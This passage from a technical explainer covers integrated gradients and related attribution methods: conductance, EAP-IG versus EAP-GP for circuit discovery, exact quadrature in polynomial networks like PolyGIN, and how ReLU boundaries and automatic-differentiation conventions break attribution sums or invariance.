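The example network shows that the choice matters. These are the scores of h₁ and h₂ for the change from (0, 0) to (4, 2):

| Method | h₁ | h₂ | Sum |
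|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient on the input path × change in activation | 4.875 | −0.75 | 4.125 |
| IG on a straight path between the activations | 4.2 | −1.2 | 3 |
| Conductance | 4.5 | −1.5 | 3 |

As in the comparison with DeepLIFT, the activations follow a piecewise linear path rather than a straight one, so the first method loses completeness. Conductance corrects this by multiplying the gradient at each point by the activation's rate of change there. In a ReLU network this product is constant on each piece, so conductance also has an exact sum.

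Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, tested conductance on the image classifier ResNet-152. Removing the units with the highest average conductance from a convolutional layer quickly destroyed the classifier's accuracy. In a dense layer near the output, the order of removal made little difference.

Users of EAP-IG typically take five steps, while Sotoudeh and Thakur needed 92 to 278 samples on average for small image classifiers. Five steps may be enough because circuit finding needs only a ranking of the edges, usually averaged over many prompts.

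Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *EAP-GP*, argue that the straight path wastes samples. For one edge in GPT-2 Small, the gradient was close to zero on the first and last fifths of the path. Their method, EAP-GP, chooses each step by gradient descent so that the model's output moves towards its value for the corrupted activation. They kept 2.5% of the edges and measured how much of the model's performance the resulting circuit preserved, on a scale where 0% is the performance on corrupted prompts:

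| Method | Amy and Laura task | Greater-than task | Time for the first task |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG, 5 steps | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP, 5 steps | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

EAP-GP computes a different quantity, not a more accurate estimate of the same integral. In the published algorithm, every step has length 1 regardless of the distance to the corrupted activation, so the path may not end there. The score also multiplies an average gradient by the total change in activation, which does not guarantee completeness when the path bends. Taking more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse.

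*Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) later found the opposite ranking, with an area under the faithfulness curve of 0.87 for EAP-IG and −0.97 for EAP-GP on the same kind of task. This does not refute the original results, because the experiment used a less computationally demanding approximation of EAP-GP that nobody had checked against them. It does suggest that EAP-GP's advantage depends on implementation details. According to the toolkit *CircuitKIT* (2026), which includes both methods, EAP-GP needs about twice as much computation as EAP-IG, compared with nearly five times as much in the table.

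The evidence that averaging along a path improves on a single gradient is more consistent. *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models* (2026) compares EAP and EAP-IG in eight combinations of model and prompt type, and EAP-IG's circuit was more faithful in seven. On an instruction-tuned Llama, EAP's score fell from 0.958 to 0.840 on one contrast, while EAP-IG's stayed above 0.91 in all the instruction-tuned settings.

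*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) checks the gradient methods against direct removal of each edge in GPT-2. With both approaches, a circuit found on one task was faithful only to that task, while a circuit found on a mixture of two tasks was faithful to both. These experiments test which edges the methods select, not how closely five steps approximate the integral.

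*Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, November 2026) ranks a model's components by computing gradients with respect to its weights on many paraphrases and looking for directions that the gradients share. This alternative requires neither a path nor a corrupted prompt. On twelve tasks in two small language models, it performed about as well as EAP and its variants, or better, although the evaluation still replaced activations with corrupted ones.

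### Networks for which a few samples are exact

Designers can also choose an architecture that keeps the integral easy to compute. Feng and colleagues did this with PolyGIN, a graph network, which is a type of network that makes predictions about structures such as molecules. PolyGIN uses the activation z + θz² with a learned θ, replaces normalization with multiplication by learned constants, and is otherwise linear.

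Each block at most doubles the degree of the polynomial the network computes. After L blocks, the output has degree at most 2ᴸ, so each partial derivative along a straight path is a polynomial in t of degree at most 2ᴸ − 1. Gauss–Legendre quadrature with n points is exact up to degree 2n − 1, so 2ᴸ⁻¹ points are enough.

With one block, a single gradient at the midpoint of the path gives exact integrated gradients. For F = x₁x₂ on the path from (0, 0) to (4, 2), the midpoint gradient is (1, 2), and multiplying it by the displacement gives (4, 4). These attributions sum to 8, the change in output.

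If the polynomial is known explicitly, sampling is unnecessary. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that IG divides a product of powers of the features' displacements among the features in proportion to their exponents. With a zero baseline, for example, IG attributes two thirds of the value of x₁²x₂ to x₁ and one third to x₂.

If a layer multiplies the outputs of pairs of ReLU units and the rest of the network is linear, the output is quadratic on each piece of the path, so one gradient at the piece's midpoint still gives the exact integral over that piece.

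In Feng and colleagues' experiments, a network with four blocks needed eight points, and the completeness gap fell to rounding error. PolyGIN's accuracy was within one percentage point of an ordinary graph network's on all five datasets, although PolyGIN trained for more epochs on three of them. In tests that hide parts of the graph, its attributions did better than those of other methods, including IG with 50 points. Exact integration probably explains little of that advantage over IG, because 50 points should already be accurate on such a smooth function.

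The number of points doubles with every block, so a network with twelve blocks would need 2,048. Repeated squaring can also make the values inside the network very large. The guarantee covers logits, but not softmax probabilities, ReLU networks or networks with softmax attention.

### When the path runs along a boundary

A network can be piecewise linear and still have no exact sum for a particular path. The function |x₁ − x₂| equals ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and both units switch on the diagonal x₁ = x₂. With baseline (0, 0), the path to an input just off the diagonal stays on one side of it:

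| Input | Output | Gradient along the path | IG |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 1) | 0.01 | (1, −1) | (1.01, −1) |
| (1, 1.01) | 0.01 | (−1, 1) | (−1, 1.01) |

The inputs are almost identical and have the same output, but their attributions have opposite signs. IG is undefined at (1, 1), where the whole path lies on the diagonal.

Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG can fail to be Lipschitz in the input for networks with ReLU or max, as it does here. They also prove that IG is Lipschitz for smooth networks. If the gradient has Lipschitz constant L, no partial derivative is larger than M, and feature i ranges over an interval of length r, then a change in the input changes IGᵢ by at most (M + rL/2) times the size of the change.

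The jump occurs because the baseline lies on the boundary. If the baseline moves to (0, 0.1), the attributions change continuously but still quickly. They are (−1, 0.9) for the input (1, 1) and (0, 0) for (1.1, 1).

*Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026) introduces ERIG, a method meant to make attributions change less when the input changes slightly. Like the sigmoid formula, ERIG divides each change in output among the features, but it sets their shares by taking the softmax of the squared partial derivatives divided by a temperature τ. The paper reports attributions that are on average about 47 times as stable as those of the next-best method.

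One drawback of ERIG is that it gives every feature a positive share of a rise in output, even a feature whose derivative is zero. With τ = 3, a setting reported to be effective for several models, ERIG gives about (2.37, 0.63) for the logit of the example network. The output rises only in regions where x₂ has no effect, yet x₂ gets about a fifth of the credit.

### What automatic differentiation returns on a boundary

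Deep learning libraries return a value even where the gradient is undefined. They use automatic differentiation, which applies the chain rule to each operation and usually sets the derivative of ReLU at zero to 0. The result can depend on how the programmer wrote the function.

On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), computing max(x₁, x₂) as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) gives attributions of (0, 1), while computing it as x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) gives (1, 0). Both pairs add up to 1, the change in output, but implementation invariance fails because the attributions depend on which formula is used.

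Armenta gives an example of the same problem at a single point. The functions x and ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(1 − x) + 1 are identical, but under this convention their slopes at x = 1 are 1 and 0. Armenta states that IG satisfies implementation invariance everywhere. This is true of the integral where it exists, because a single point doesn't change its value, but the computed version can violate invariance when the path stays on a boundary.

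The exact sum can fail even for a linear function. The code x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − x₁) computes x₁, so the correct attributions on the diagonal x₁ = x₂ are (1, 0). Automatic differentiation sets both ReLU derivatives to 0 there and returns (0, 1), which attributes the whole output to x₂ even though the function doesn't depend on it.

Automatic differentiation can return values that are not true gradients. Jérôme Bolte and Edouard Pauwels proved that, for a broad class of functions that includes ReLU networks, the values it returns still satisfy the chain rule at almost every point of any ordinary path. Integrating them along the path therefore gives the correct change in output, so completeness still holds.

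Let z(t) be the input to a unit of a ReLU network at point t on a straight path. Where z is not zero, the usual chain rule applies. If z stays at zero over a stretch of the path, neither z nor the unit's output changes there, so the product s × 0 gives the correct rate of change whatever slope s the software uses for ReLU at zero. Applying this argument layer by layer shows that g · d is correct at almost every point. The individual entries of g can still depend on s, so a correct total can be divided incorrectly among the features.

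### Rules for breaking ties

A different slope at zero helps in some cases. With a slope of 1/2, both ways of writing the maximum give (1/2, 1/2). Another option is to replace ReLU with softplus, a smooth function that approaches ReLU as its sharpness increases. But a redundant ReLU is enough to change either answer:

| Code for max(x₁, x₂) | Slope 0 at zero | Slope 1/2 at zero | Softplus |
|---|---|---|---|
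| x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x₂ + ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − x₂)) | (0, 1) | (1/4, 3/4) | (1/3, 2/3) |

The softplus values are the same at every sharpness, so bringing softplus closer to ReLU does not remove the disagreement. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that attributions from softplus networks converge to IG for the ReLU network, but only if almost none of the path lies on a boundary.

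Economists faced the same problem with cost functions that have kinks. In 1988, Jean-François Mertens extended the Aumann–Shapley value to non-differentiable cases, and Ori Haimanko later applied this approach to cost sharing. The method shifts the path off the boundary by a tiny random amount and averages the gradients over all possible shifts. If the path runs along a single boundary, it is equally likely to land on either side, so the result is the average of the two gradients. For max(x₁, x₂), this gives (1/2, 1/2). The method uses only the function's values, so the result doesn't depend on how the function is coded.

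The random pushes follow a Cauchy distribution, so the average of several independent pushes has the same distribution as each one. This property matters when more than two regions meet. In max(x₁, x₂, (x₃ + x₄)/2) on the diagonal, each of the three arguments is equally likely to be the largest after the push, so each gets a third of the credit. With normally distributed pushes, the average of x₃ and x₄ would vary less than x₁ or x₂, so it would be the largest less often.

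No such rule removes the discontinuity. For |x₁ − x₂|, the rule gives attributions of (0, 0) at (1, 1), but at nearby points they are still close to (1, −1) where x₁ > x₂ and (−1, 1) where x₁ < x₂.

### How often this happens in practice

A path can run along a flat part of a boundary only if both its ends satisfy the same linear equation exactly. This has probability zero if the inputs come from a continuous distribution and the baseline is fixed. But it can occur with images, because pixels take only a limited number of values and many images contain areas of a single colour.

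Max-pooling is probably the most common case. On the path from a black baseline to an image with a plain white background, a convolution produces the same value at every position well inside the background, so all the entries in a pooling window there are tied along the whole path. The software picks one, often the first. Each entry depends on a slightly different patch of pixels, so the choice moves credit between neighbouring pixels. In an early layer the credit moves by only a few pixels, and the total credit stays the same.

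A ReLU unit can have the same problem if its bias is zero and its weights sum to exactly zero, as in an edge-detecting filter. Its input is then zero along the whole path wherever the image is uniform. Trained weights rarely cancel exactly, though exact cancellation could be more common in networks that store weights as small integers. Black areas don't cause this problem in the first layer, because the pixels that feed the unit have zero displacement and get zero attribution anyway.

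A program that has already found the crossings can easily check each piece for units whose input stays at zero. No unit changes sign inside a piece, so a unit whose input is zero at the midpoint has zero input throughout. The test should allow a small tolerance, because rounding can make an exact zero slightly positive or negative. If the program finds such a unit, or a tie in a pooling window, it can shift the whole path slightly in a few random directions and recompute the attributions to measure how much they depend on that unit or tie.
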